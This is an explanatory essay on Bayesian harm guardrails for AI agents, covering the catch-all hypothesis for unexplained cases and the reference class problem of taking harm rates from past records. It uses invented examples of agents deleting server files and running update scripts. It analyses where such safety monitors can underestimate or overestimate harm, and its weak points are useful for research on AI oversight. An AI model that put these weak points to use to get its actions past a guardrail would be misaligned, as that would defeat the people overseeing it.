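# Base-rate harm estimates for explanations an AI guardrail does not represent, and the reference class problem

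## How a harm guardrail averages over hypotheses, and what it leaves out

A harm guardrail estimates the probability that an AI system's proposed action will cause harm, and blocks the action if the estimate passes a threshold. In some proposals, the guardrail makes a Bayesian estimate by averaging the harm predictions of several competing hypotheses about the world, weighting each by how well it fits the evidence. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) calls the plain version a "posterior predictive guardrail". *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) includes a guardrail of the same family in a larger design from LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded.

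An average over hypotheses covers only those the guardrail has formed, and the truth may not be among them. The guardrail therefore also needs a harm rate for situations it cannot explain. One proposal is to estimate that rate from how often earlier actions, incidents or similar contexts ended in harm. Whether any past record can justify the estimate depends first on what the rate is meant to represent.

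### From evidence to a harm estimate

Suppose someone asks an AI agent (a model that acts through tools such as a command line) to free up space on a company server, and the agent proposes to delete a directory of old files. Its guardrail has formed two hypotheses. The files may be left over from finished jobs, or a running program may still read them. These are represented hypotheses, meaning explanations that the guardrail has formed and can use to compute a probability of harm.

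Each hypothesis starts with a prior, its probability before the guardrail looks at the evidence at hand. Say the leftovers hypothesis gets 0.7 and the in-use hypothesis 0.2. The agent then lists the directory and finds that no file has changed for a month. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true: perhaps 0.5 for leftovers and 0.1 for files in use. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.35 and 0.02. Dividing each product by the sum of all such products gives the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after the evidence. For a hypothesis Hᵢ and evidence E this is Bayes's theorem:

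P(Hᵢ | E) = P(Hᵢ) P(E | Hᵢ) / Σⱼ P(Hⱼ) P(E | Hⱼ)

The denominator has to sum over every possibility, but the two priors add up to only 0.9. The other 0.1 belongs to the catch-all hypothesis, which is that none of the represented hypotheses is true. The physicist and philosopher Abner Shimony called it "the catchall" in 1970, as the philosopher of science Wesley Salmon notes in *The Appraisal of Theories* (1990). Suppose for now that the evidence has a probability of 0.3 under the catch-all. Its product is then 0.03, the three products sum to 0.40, and the posteriors are 0.875 for leftovers, 0.05 for files in use and 0.075 for the catch-all.

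Write pᵢ for the posterior of the i-th represented hypothesis and hᵢ for the probability of harm if that hypothesis is true. Write u for the residual probability, the posterior of the catch-all, and h for the catch-all harm rate, the probability of harm if the catch-all is true. The law of total probability then gives

P(harm) = Σ pᵢhᵢ + uh, where Σ pᵢ = 1 − u

If deletion does damage with probability 0.002 when the files are leftovers and 0.6 when a program is using them, the represented hypotheses contribute 0.875 × 0.002 + 0.05 × 0.6, or about 0.032. The catch-all adds 0.075h, so the total is 3.2 percent if h is 0 and 10.7 percent if h is 1. A guardrail with a 5 percent threshold allows the deletion if h is below about 0.24 and blocks it otherwise, even though it has no hypothesis from which to calculate h.

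LawZero's slightly different rule compares the log-odds of harm if the system releases an output with the log-odds if it abstains, and withholds the output when the difference is too large. The problem remains because each side of the comparison has its own catch-all term, and the two terms may differ.

### Two unknowns in the last term

The product uh combines the residual probability u that an explanation is missing with h, how bad the case is if one is. Either can be high while the other is low. An agent summarising an odd document may well lack the right explanation of where the document came from, but h is low because hardly any explanation would make a summary dangerous. An agent adjusting a valve in a chemical plant may understand the plant almost perfectly, which makes u small, yet h may be high because the few cases it doesn't understand may be the ones that cause explosions.

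Most of the philosophical literature concerns u, which the statistician L. J. Savage took to be small. In a discussion printed in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage 1962), the statistician George Barnard objected that probabilities sum to one only over a complete list of hypotheses, and that nobody can write such a list. Savage replied that you can always complete the list by adding "something else", and he thought this would work so long as you can tell yourself in good faith that "something else" is rather improbable.

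Shimony, by contrast, advised giving the hypotheses on the table fairly low priors and the catch-all a fairly high one because, as Salmon reports in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*, experience shows that science is difficult and frustrating. But Shimony also limited how low those priors could go. The "tempering condition", which Shimony defends against a critic in *Vindication*, requires that every seriously proposed hypothesis get enough prior probability to have a chance of acceptance by the end of an investigation. There is a wide range of possible values for u between that limit and Savage's good faith.

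The philosopher Kyle Stanford gave a historical argument for not letting u shrink too far. Scientists have repeatedly settled on the best theory they had when nobody had thought of a serious rival that the evidence of the day supported equally well. Stanford calls these rivals unconceived alternatives, and infers from the record that today's theories typically have them too. Rowbottom, in *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives*, argues that the worry survives without this inference from past to present. Evidence can show that a theory beats its known rivals, but concluding that the theory is probably true also requires some reason to think that no serious unknown rival exists. Rowbottom adds that the probability of the evidence on the catch-all is unstable, because someone may set it low and then have to raise it sharply on hearing of a single new theory that predicts the evidence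 well.

If Stanford is right, a guardrail should keep u well above zero even when one of its hypotheses fits everything it has seen. But this implies nothing about h, because a history of overlooked theories is a record of errors, and errors are not always harmful. Being wrong about the month-old files, for example, may or may not mean deleting something that matters.

### Why the catch-all makes no prediction

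The guardrail estimates each hᵢ by working out what would happen if the hypothesis were true. If a running program reads the files, then deleting them will crash it, and the guardrail can estimate how often a crash of that kind does damage. It can't do this for "none of the above", which doesn't specify what would happen. Barnard asked for the probability that a penny comes up heads given the hypothesis "something else", and answered "We do not know", because computing a probability for data requires a very well defined hypothesis. Savage had already conceded that probabilities given "something else" are likely to be "particularly vague", which he called an unpleasant reality.

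Salmon explained where the vagueness comes from. The catch-all is a disjunction, an "or" statement running over all the hypotheses nobody has thought of. For the guardrail that means

h = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + w₃g₃ + …

where each g is the harm probability on one unformed hypothesis and each w is that hypothesis's share of the catch-all's probability. To fill in any g the system would have to form the hypothesis, and to fill in the w's it would have to form all of them. One known term does not help much either. As Salmon observes about evidence, some hypothesis hidden in the catch-all may make the evidence certain, and that fixes nothing about the probability of the evidence on the whole disjunction. Salmon's verdict in *The Appraisal of Theories* was that the question is "utterly intractable", since an answer would require predicting the future course of science.

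Examples of what the catch-all might contain can mislead, because a hypothesis is no longer in the catch-all once the system represents it. If the system represents the possibility that the directory is a link to another team's archive, or that a court has ordered the company to keep the files, it can compute a harm probability for that possibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* give a medical example: when researchers discover a new disease, it becomes an explicit hypothesis about what is causing a patient's symptoms, and a smaller catch-all replaces the old one. The explanations in the smaller catch-all are still unspecified.

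The blank also affects u. The example's figure of 0.3 for the probability of the evidence on the catch-all was made up. If that figure varies from 0 to 1 with everything else fixed, u varies from 0 to about 0.21. The guardrail therefore needs two numbers that the catch-all doesn't supply, though there is some indirect evidence about u. In Salmon's example, David Brewster found dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight that had passed through certain gases. Neither the wave theory of light nor the particle theory could account for them, and with hindsight, Salmon writes, the catch-all "was looking very strong at this point". Evidence that fits every represented hypothesis badly is a reason to raise u, but it isn't a comparable guide to h.

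Salmon found a way around the catch-all for science. Scientists choosing between two theories need only the ratio of their posteriors. Both posteriors have the same denominator in Bayes's theorem, so it cancels, and the catch-all disappears with it. In the server example, the leftovers hypothesis is 17.5 times as probable as the in-use hypothesis (0.35 against 0.02), regardless of the catch-all. But a guardrail has to decide whether the probability of harm is above or below 5 percent, and the ratio between two hypotheses doesn't determine that probability.

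### Leaving the remainder out is also an estimate

The obvious response is to drop the catch-all and rescale the represented hypotheses so that their probabilities sum to 1. Each pᵢ becomes pᵢ/(1 − u), and the harm estimate becomes

h̄ = Σ pᵢhᵢ / (1 − u)

which is the average harm of the represented hypotheses. Now put the catch-all back and set its harm rate h equal to h̄. Since Σ pᵢhᵢ = (1 − u)h̄, the full formula gives

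P(harm) = (1 − u)h̄ + uh̄ = h̄

The two procedures give the same number. Conversely, if u is above zero and the full formula equals h̄, then uh must equal uh̄, so h must equal h̄. A guardrail that ignores unexplained cases in effect estimates their harm rate as the average for the cases it can explain. In the server example, that rate is 0.032/0.925, or about 3.4 percent, and the guardrail allows the deletion.

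Dropping the catch-all without rescaling amounts to a different estimate, h = 0. None of these options is neutral. The error from rescaling is u(h − h̄). The rescaled figure is too high if unexplained cases are safer than explained ones, and too low, by as much as 7 percentage points in the example, if they are more dangerous.

The statistician Dennis Lindley gave a respectable defence of rescaling in the 1962 exchange. Lindley said that a posterior distribution only describes the hypotheses people have suggested so far, and is conditional on there being nothing new. If somebody suggests a brilliant new hypothesis tomorrow, "well of course we bring it in". Lindley gave the unlisted hypotheses a probability of ε, the letter mathematicians use for small quantities. Barnard remarked that the "choice of letter has an emotional significance" and that ε might be anything up to 1.

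h̄ is correct when read as a conditional probability, the probability of harm given that one of the represented hypotheses is true. Problems arise when someone uses it for a decision that is not conditional. Egon Pearson commented that you begin by knowing perfectly well that the probabilities are conditional, "and when you come to the answer you forget about it". I. J. Good, another statistician in the room, suggested making a conditional bet, which is off if the condition fails. Barnard agreed that one could, but said that this was not the aim. An agent that deletes a directory has not made a conditional bet, because the files stay deleted even if the true explanation was missing from the list.

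Barnard had a second objection, which matters for any guardrail with a fixed threshold. Suppose a statistician assigns a probability of one third to each of two pennies being fair, after considering a different list of alternatives for each. Barnard saw no reason to treat the two probabilities alike, because they rest on different conditions. Lindley disagreed and was willing to bet at the same odds on both. A guardrail that rescales the probabilities of its listed hypotheses to sum to one also treats such figures alike. Suppose it gives two commands the same 3 percent chance of harm, but its list of hypotheses leaves out 1 percent of the probability for the first and 40 percent for the second. It will treat the commands as equally safe, although the true chance of harm is at most 4 percent for the first and could be above 41 percent for the second.

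### Realizability in the current designs

The two guardrail papers handle the missing hypothesis mainly by assuming realizability, which means that the true hypothesis is among those the system represents. The 2024 paper introduces this assumption with the example of a committee of wise people who hold a range of theories, all equally compatible with the data. One unknown member has the correct theory. Averaging their harm predictions is like letting them vote, and the correct member may be outvoted. Bengio and colleagues respond with bounds based on the most alarming theory that is still plausible. But the example assumes that somebody on the committee is right. In the mathematics, this becomes the condition that the true theory has a prior above zero. Bayes's theorem multiplies priors, so a theory with a prior of zero stays at zero however much evidence favours it.

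When the condition fails and the observations are independent and come from a fixed source, Bengio and colleagues note that the posterior concentrates on the theories in the set with the smallest relative entropy to the truth, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Suppose Barnard's penny is fair, but the only two hypotheses, given equal priors, are that it lands heads 60 percent of the time or 30 percent of the time. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the odds favour the first hypothesis by nearly 800 to 1. That hypothesis is false, and further tosses will only raise its probability. The winning theory is also only the closest on the observations as a whole, so it could match a million routine events and still be badly wrong about the rare one that does harm.

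The 2024 paper lists this as an open problem. It suggests that future work might use partial explanations, like the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong, instead of one theory that has to model everything correctly.

The 2026 paper keeps realizability as a formal requirement, meaning that its class of causal models must contain at least one that is correct. Bengio and colleagues defend this requirement by making the class enormous. A causal model can be any program or description in natural language, mathematics and computer code, of any length. They appeal to the Church–Turing thesis, the principle that a general-purpose programming language can express any computation, to argue that the class can express every known scientific model. Each model gets a positive prior, with shorter ones exponentially favoured. If they are right that the class contains a correct model, the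 ideal posterior has no catch-all and u is zero.

This argument is strong as a claim about what the language can express, but much weaker as a claim about what a running system will take into account. No computer can average over every program, and the system is not designed to. Its Predictor is a neural network that assigns probabilities to statements. A companion model, the Explainer, proposes a small set of statements that might bear on a question, and the Predictor evaluates them and averages over the results. A hypothesis that the Explainer never proposes is not explicitly included in the answer, whatever its prior. If the Explainer proposes the right statement once in a thousand draws, a hundred draws will miss it about nine times in ten. A long explanation may also have a low prior. If each extra bit of description halves the prior, an explanation that takes 20 more bits than its rival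 starts out about a million times less probable. Causal models can be any length, but the Predictor only accepts questions of limited length, so a correct model could be too long to submit in one piece.

When a question involves somebody's assertion, the design requires the Explainer to include the truth of that assertion among the statements it considers. This is a useful safeguard for explanations that someone has already stated, but it doesn't cover Stanford's unconceived alternatives.

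So a residual probability returns in practice even if realizability holds in principle, and it brings an unnamed catch-all harm rate. The Predictor draws truth values for the statements that the Explainer proposes, and in some draws all of them may be false. It still has to return a probability of harm for such a draw. With no explicit hypothesis to rely on, it returns whatever the network has learned to output when all the proposed statements are false. That number is not zero, and it need not equal the average h̄.

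Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their accuracy guarantee covers typical questions and that a Predictor with finite training may be overconfident on rare ones. They compare this to an established scientific theory failing when experiments reach untested conditions. They leave as a separate question whether the ideal posterior, which is also based on finite data, captures the hazards that matter.

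## The argument for giving unexplained cases an average harm rate

The catch-all hypothesis makes no prediction, so a guardrail can't calculate the catch-all harm rate h the way it calculates the others. It could still take h from experience. An insurer sets the price of car cover without working out how each of next year's crashes will come about, because it knows how often similar drivers crashed before. For a guardrail, the same reasoning runs:

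1. The present case belongs to a class C.
2. Of the past cases in C, a fraction f turned out harmful.
3. Nothing else known about the present case bears on whether it will do harm.
4. So h = f.

The step to the last line is a direct inference, from a frequency in a class to a probability for one member of it. People often reason this way, as when a passenger boards a plane confident that it will land safely because nearly all flights do. But a passenger who sees flames coming from an engine can no longer rely on the third premise.

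The argument avoids the difficulty that led Salmon to call the catch-all intractable. A frequency estimates the sum over unformed explanations all at once, much as you can find the average weight of the letters in a sack without opening any. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson give the example of someone deciding whether to cycle or drive to work, who can put a probability on "some unusual road incident occurs" without thinking through the collisions and swooping magpies that would count as one. They suggest that a catch-all is more abstract than an everyday proposition like this but not different in kind.

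The strongest defence of the argument is that the guardrail has to use some harm rate h for unexplained cases. It can set h to 0 or 1, or accept the rate that rescaling implies, but all of these choices can be made without looking at past cases. An observed frequency is calculated from past cases, and later cases can show that it is wrong.

### How the choice of rate decides the verdict

Suppose an agent that maintains a clinic's booking system proposes to run an update script from a supplier. Its guardrail blocks any action with a probability of harm above 0.001. The represented hypotheses about what the script does contribute 0.0001 to the estimate, and the residual probability u is 0.05, so

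P(harm) = 0.0001 + 0.05h

The clinic's engineers find two records that might supply h. Of all the actions the agent has ever taken, 1 in 1,000 did harm. Of the much smaller number for which the true explanation turned out to be missing from the guardrail's list, 1 in 10 did. (These rates are invented, like the rest of the example.)

| Source of h | h | P(harm) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume unexplained cases are harmless | 0 | 0.0001 | Allow |
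| Drop the catch-all and rescale | 0.000105 | 0.000105 | Allow |
| All past actions | 0.001 | 0.00015 | Allow |
| Past actions with a missing explanation | 0.1 | 0.0051 | Block |
| Assume unexplained cases are always harmful | 1 | 0.0501 | Block |

The verdict changes at h = 0.018, where 0.0001 + 0.05h equals 0.001. Both records are accurate, but one gives a rate above 0.018 and the other a rate below it. In this case, the verdict depends entirely on which record the engineers pick, despite the guardrail's detailed work on the hypotheses it represents.

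The flip point is (t − r)/u, where r is the represented contribution and t is the threshold, so it falls as u rises. In this example, the guardrail would allow the script with an h of up to 0.09 if u were 0.01, but only up to 0.0045 if u were 0.2. If u were below 0.0009, it would allow the script even if every unexplained case were harmful. A guardrail that always sets h to 1 would therefore allow the script only if it assigned a probability of at least 99.91 percent to its list containing the true explanation.

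Every verdict also implies a bound on h. Anyone who accepts the other numbers and allows the script is acting as if h were no more than 0.018. Steele and Stefánsson apply this kind of inference to a policy-maker considering solar radiation management, which would cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. A policy-maker who prefers the scheme in every contingency they can describe, but still rejects it, must expect the contingencies they can't describe to be bad enough to outweigh the rest.

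A harm rate can be checked against a run of harmless cases. If 10 percent of unexplained cases did harm, and cases were independent, a run of 29 without harm would have a probability just under 5 percent. For a rate of 1.8 percent, the corresponding run is 165 cases. Those numbers are manageable, but a guardrail in service interferes with the count, because blocking an action prevents anyone from observing whether it would have been harmless. *G-CARB* (2026), which deals with harm that builds up over several of an agent's actions, defines its basic record as an "ungated" episode, meaning one with no gate to stop it. Incidents will eventually expose the error if h is too low, but if h is too high, the guardrail may block the very cases that would have shown this.

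### The same unknown in scientific risk estimates

Risk analysts met this problem well before anyone proposed it for AI guardrails. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a scientific report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is only the probability given that the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

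P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Here P(not A) corresponds to u, and P(X | not A) corresponds to h. The match is imperfect because a risk argument can fail through an arithmetic error as well as a missing explanation.

In their first example, both unknowns are one in a thousand. The probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the second term. Ord and colleagues accept that doubt about an argument can in general raise or lower a probability. But when the report's figure is tiny, almost any value of P(X | not A) is larger, so the correction raises the estimate. Likewise, the update script's represented hypotheses have an average harm rate of about 1 in 10,000, so any reference class with a higher rate will raise the estimate.

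For P(not A), Ord and colleagues do have frequencies to work from. A study of the biomedical database MEDLINE found that journals had retracted 6.3 papers in every 100,000. It also estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Studies of hospital drug charts imply dose errors in about 1 to 2 percent of administrations. Ord and colleagues expect risk analysts to make fewer arithmetic errors than this, though not by many orders of magnitude, and they consider 1 in 1,000 a reasonable error rate for a simple calculation. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, roughly 11 percent of statistical results were flawed, mostly through rounding and transcription. Audits of working spreadsheets found error rates of around 88 percent. These base rates for u differ by a factor of more than 10,000,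 depending on what counts as an argument and what counts as a failure.

One of their cases shows why a failure rate for arguments can't be used as a harm rate. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven started up, physicists considered whether it might produce "strange matter" that would convert the whole planet into strange matter too. An influential analysis put the probability below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis needed about 30 steps, so an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3 percent chance of a flaw, far more than the risk it reported. It was in fact flawed, because it relied partly on the survival of the Earth and other bodies under natural cosmic-ray collisions, and people can only observe a planet that has survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Although the argument was unsound,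 the danger was still negligible, and their corrected estimate of below 1 in a trillion per year was lower than the original.

Ord and colleagues work through the numbers for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running it, and 6.5 billion people were alive at the time, the product P(X | not A) P(not A) must stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even on the generous assumption that only one safety argument in 10,000 of this quality has a serious error, P(X | not A) would have to be below 0.15 percent. They write that "we really have very little idea of what value to put on" this probability, and that it would be overly bold to set it so low without a substantive argument.

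They don't offer a base rate for it, and it is hard to see where one could come from, since there is no record of planets lost after faulty safety reports. Instead, they work out how low the unknown would have to be for the risk to be acceptable, and ask whether anyone can justify a value that low. The engineers can use the figure of 0.018 in the same way for the update script. They may be unable to estimate h, but they can still ask what reason they have to think it is below 1.8 percent.

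When the calculated probability is very small, the second term dominates. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which takes up Ord and colleagues' point, reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. No estimate of the chance that a human argument is wrong is anywhere near that low, so the calculated figure contributes essentially nothing to P(X).

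Ord and colleagues suggest making progress on P(not A) by adding independent arguments. The 2008 analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, which Mangano co-wrote, first argues that they would decay. If they did not, they would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, and charged ones made by cosmic rays would already have stopped inside bodies such as the Earth, which has survived. If that argument also failed, the long lives of white dwarfs and neutron stars would rule out black holes that could consume the Earth quickly. Each argument covers part of the gap left by the one before. A guardrail could likewise reduce u by checking the script independently, for instance by running it on a copy of the booking system. But u would have to fall from 0.05 to below 0.0009 before h stopped mattering altogether.

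Some people objected that this reasoning would forbid every action, because nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that, without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the expected losses balance. This reply works when the decision compares acting with abstaining, as the guardrail of Bengio and colleagues at LawZero does. It doesn't help a guardrail that compares a single probability with a fixed threshold. It also fails when waiting is clearly safer than acting. For example, the clinic can probably leave its update until Monday.

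### What past surprises support

In *Inductive Reasoning About Unawareness* (2012), the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin start by asking whether a person can reason at all about possibilities they have never thought of. They model a player who sees only part of the game they are playing. They prove that, in the standard logic of belief, this player can never believe that they are unaware of something, because they test every statement against the part of the game they can see, and nothing is missing from that part.

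Grant and Quiggin say that "historical induction" supports a statement if the player believes it was true at some point in the past and doesn't believe it was ever false. The statement "there is something I am unaware of" meets both conditions for a player who has had a surprise. The player knows it was true before the surprise and can't know of any time when it was false, because nobody can check that nothing is missing. Past surprises therefore give the player reason to expect more. The player also has reason to think they are overlooking something if everyone else in the game is.

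A single surprise can be enough to meet this definition. A player surprised once in a thousand moves gets the same inductive support as one surprised every time. The definition therefore gives a reason to keep u above zero but doesn't determine how far above. But Grant and Quiggin also allow that someone who has coped well with simple problems may treat the next simple one as a "small world", in which they can ignore unconsidered possibilities. For a guardrail, this would mean setting u to about zero for tasks below some level of complexity, though Grant and Quiggin caution that surprises can still happen there.

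The severity of surprises is a separate matter. In a companion paper, *Bounded Awareness, Heuristics and the Precautionary Principle* (2012), Grant and Quiggin consider someone deciding whether to approve a project that may have unknown environmental hazards. They draw the decision as a tree and put question marks where the payoffs of the unforeseen branches should go. They write that their form of induction "does not provide a basis for well-defined subjective probabilities". Surprises can also be good, and people fund basic research in the hope of discoveries they can't predict. Grant and Quiggin's case for precaution therefore depends on most surprises being unpleasant, in which case an analysis of known risks will make poorly understood options look better than they are.

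They propose rules of thumb instead of a rate. The strict rule is to avoid any course of action open to unfavourable surprises if a safe option exists. They show that this rule beats ordinary calculation only when the option the calculation favours would do worse on average than the safe one, with every possibility counted. The decision-maker can't work that out in advance, though a record of how similar decisions went may help. The milder rule permits a risky plan if it includes a fallback that limits the loss, such as paying for a study first and cancelling the project if it finds a serious hazard.

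Steele and Stefánsson go further and use past surprises to judge how good or bad future ones will be, as well as whether there will be any. They say a policy-maker considering solar radiation management may judge the catch-all to be bad because the unforeseen results of major technological change have been bad in the past. They contrast this with the view that people can only consult their general attitude to surprise or discovery, which they find in work by the philosopher Laurie Paul and the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø. Steele and Stefánsson's view is stronger for harm, because how someone feels about surprises is no evidence about whether a script will wipe a database. Their example is close to the argument from f to h, but it supports only a judgement that the unforeseen results will be bad, not an estimate of the harm rate, because they don't count how many technological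 changes had bad unforeseen results or how many went smoothly.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is nearly always true, but several classes can satisfy it at once. The update script belongs to the class of all the agent's actions, but also to the classes of scripts from this supplier, changes to booking systems, and jobs that nobody at the clinic has read line by line. Each class may have its own f, and philosophers call the choice among them the reference class problem. Guardrails face a further complication because h is the probability of harm *given that the true explanation is missing*. The natural class is therefore past cases in which the true explanation was missing, but someone usually has to investigate a case afterwards to find out whether it belongs there.

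The value of f in the second premise depends on the unit counted. Suppose an agent completes 100 runs of 200 actions each, and in ten of the runs one action leaks private data. The harm rate is 10 percent per run and 0.05 percent per action. In the running example, the guardrail blocks the script at the first rate and allows it at the second. *G-CARB* includes a proof about this kind of dilution, in which many harmless steps lower the rate assigned to one harmful action. The harm may also depend on a combination of steps. In the paper's data-leak example, an outgoing message is harmful because it carries data from an earlier private read, so counting each action separately could miss the leak.

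The count also depends on how hard anyone looked. In the retraction figures, the estimated rate under uniformly high scrutiny was 16 to 160 times the raw rate. If the clinic's engineers have missed harm on a similar scale, an apparent rate of 0.001 would mean a true rate between 0.016 and 0.16, with the flip point of 0.018 near the bottom of that range. Some failures also take a long time to appear. Ord and colleagues mention a search routine that was in the standard Java libraries for nine years before someone found that it failed on very large lists. Better records can reduce such errors, so the second premise is repairable in principle.

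The weakest premise is the third, that once you know the case is in C, nothing else you know changes the probability of harm. But h is also conditional on every represented hypothesis being false. If that makes harm more or less likely than it is in C generally, h does not equal f.

The error can be large, as in the engineers' first record. Take 100,000 past actions, all with the same represented contribution and the same u as the update script, and suppose that the guardrail's figures for both were accurate on average. At the overall rate of 1 in 1,000, 100 of these actions were harmful. The represented hypotheses account for 10 of them (0.0001 × 100,000). The other 90 must have come from the 5,000 cases in which the true explanation was missing, so the harm rate for those cases is 90 in 5,000, or 0.018, which is eighteen times the overall rate. It equals the flip point because the overall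 rate happens to equal the threshold. If the engineers used 0.001 for h, they would be treating P(harm), which already includes the unexplained cases, as the harm rate of the unexplained cases alone.

A defender of the argument can answer by narrowing C to cases in which the true explanation was missing. This is an improvement, because f then reflects whatever the lack of an explanation implies about harm. But other facts may still matter. The script might ask for an administrator password, for example, or the supplier might have changed owners last week. Grouping such cases with harmless ones makes the gate stop more of the harmless ones, and another part of the *G-CARB* proof quantifies this effect. A gate that gives harmful and harmless histories the same score has to stop both at the same rate. If a tenth of the histories are harmful and the gate may let through harm in only 1 case in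 1,000, it must stop at least 99 percent of the harmless ones.

The guardrail is also poorly equipped to judge whether the third premise holds, because it uses its hypotheses to decide which facts are relevant. For example, a request for an administrator password is alarming if the script might be stealing data, but unremarkable if every hypothesis involves routine maintenance. The fewer explanations a guardrail has, the fewer facts will seem relevant to harm, so a guardrail that understands very little about a case will readily accept the third premise.

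## The reference class problem and the rules proposed for it

Take the server example again, in which the represented hypotheses contribute 3.2 percent, u is 0.075, and the guardrail allows the agent to delete the old files if h is below about 0.24. Suppose now that the request arrives at night and that the machine is a production server, one that customers are using. The engineers go through their records and keep only past deletions whose true explanation turned out to be missing from the guardrail's list. Even then, tonight's deletion belongs to several classes. (The counts are invented.)

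| Class of past unexplained cases | Cases | Harmful | Rate | P(harm) with that rate as h | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All file deletions | 2,000 | 80 | 4% | 3.5% | Allow |
| Deletions by this model | 250 | 25 | 10% | 3.9% | Allow |
| Deletions at night on a production server | 10 | 3 | 30% | 5.4% | Block |
| Deletions by this model at night on a production server | 0 | 0 | none | none | none |

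This is the reference class problem again, and the counts alone don't determine which rate to apply.

In the nineteenth century, the logician John Venn wrote that anything has an indefinite number of properties and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. In his example, someone wants to know how likely a fifty-year-old called John Smith is to reach sixty-one. Smith is English and has consumption (tuberculosis), and Englishmen and consumptives have different death rates. Venn saw a practical limit on adding facts about Smith until the class fits him exactly, because rare combinations of attributes leave too few people to average over. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later named the problem and proposed the rule that most writers since then start from.

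### Reichenbach's narrowest class

Reichenbach's rule was to use "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled", which takes in as much of what you know about the case as the records can support. For the deletion, the result depends on whether ten cases count as reliable. With 3 harmful cases in 10, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 7 to 65 percent, compared with 7 to 14 percent for this model's deletions and 3 to 5 percent for deletions in general. If ten cases are enough, h is 30 percent and the guardrail blocks the deletion. If the engineers insist on at least a hundred, h is 10 percent and the guardrail allows it.

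Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, pointed out that the rule's two requirements, a narrow class and reliable statistics, conflict because narrowing a class usually makes its statistics less reliable. Reichenbach knew this. He held that probability applies literally only to sequences of events, that talk about the probability of a single event is "elliptical", and that practical considerations often dictate the class. This leaves the engineers to decide how much reliability to give up for a class that more closely resembles their case.

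A rule that prefers the narrower class also gives no answer when two classes overlap and neither contains the other, because neither is narrower. Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, illustrates this with a puzzle that AI researchers call the Nixon Diamond. Quakers are usually pacifists, Republicans usually are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Deletions by this model and deletions at night on a production server overlap in the same way, and the records contain no deletions that belong to both classes.

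Reichenbach thought that no inference was possible in such a case, and that the only course was to gather data on the overlap. This is sensible advice for a scientist who can wait. But to gather that data, the engineers would have to let this model delete files on production servers at night and see what happened, and the guardrail's purpose is to decide whether to allow those deletions.

### Salmon's broadest homogeneous class

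Salmon thought Reichenbach had the aim backwards. A class should be as broad as possible, so long as you have not lumped together cases with different chances. In Salmon's terms, a property C is statistically relevant to harm within a class A if

P(harm | A and C) ≠ P(harm | A)

Salmon's rule is to choose the broadest homogeneous class to which the case belongs. A class is homogeneous if no property would split it into parts with different rates, leaving aside properties you could only check by already knowing the outcome. For example, to estimate the chance that someone will be alive in ten years, you would narrow the class by age, sex, occupation and health, perhaps down to forty-two-year-old steeplejacks with advanced lung cancer. Dividing that class further by eye color would leave fewer cases without changing the rate.

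The statistician Shalizi restates the idea in modern terms by grouping together combinations of features that give the outcome the same probability, which makes each group homogeneous. If time and place affect the probability of harm from the deletion, the engineers have to move from the broad class to night-time production deletions. If the identity of the model also affects it, they have to move again, to the class with no cases.

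Salmon admitted that even perfect knowledge might not give a unique answer. For example, in an endless series of draws from an urn, red might come up on a quarter of the prime-numbered draws and three quarters of the even-numbered ones, in a perfectly random order within each group. The second draw belongs to both groups, and because 2 is the only even prime, no other draw could show which rate applies to it.

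Roth and Tolbert (2025) note in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* that homogeneity is a condition on every possible way of dividing a class, so nobody can find a homogeneous class, or even verify one, with finite data. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a deletion give more than a million combinations, and the engineers have only 2,000 cases.

As a fallback, Salmon called a class "epistemically homogeneous" when people know or suspect that some property would split it but can't say which. For instance, doctors might believe that something determines which streptococcus infections respond to penicillin but not know what it is. He called a class "practically homogeneous" when people know the relevant property but it is too much trouble to check, as with the exact motion of a tossed coin.

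Unexplained deletions are epistemically homogeneous almost by definition, because the missing explanation is the property that would split the class. Some did no harm because the files were duplicates, and others did harm because a backup depended on them. Salmon's rule therefore permits the guardrail to use the class rate, which is the best it can do with the information it has. This is a weak reason to trust the rate, though, since a class passes the test more easily when less is known about it. Salmon also advises trying to learn enough to divide the class better when something important is at stake, which is more useful here. The agent could open a few of the files before anyone decides whether to delete them.

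### Kyburg's intervals and the overlap

The philosopher Henry Kyburg built a theory called evidential probability around the choice of a reference class. The theory uses intervals because a sample shows only the range in which a rate probably lies. In the version Kyburg developed with Choh Man Teng, two intervals conflict if neither lies inside the other. When they don't conflict, you use the tighter interval. When they conflict and one class contains the other, you use the interval for the narrower class. When they conflict and neither class contains the other, you use the whole range that the two intervals cover.

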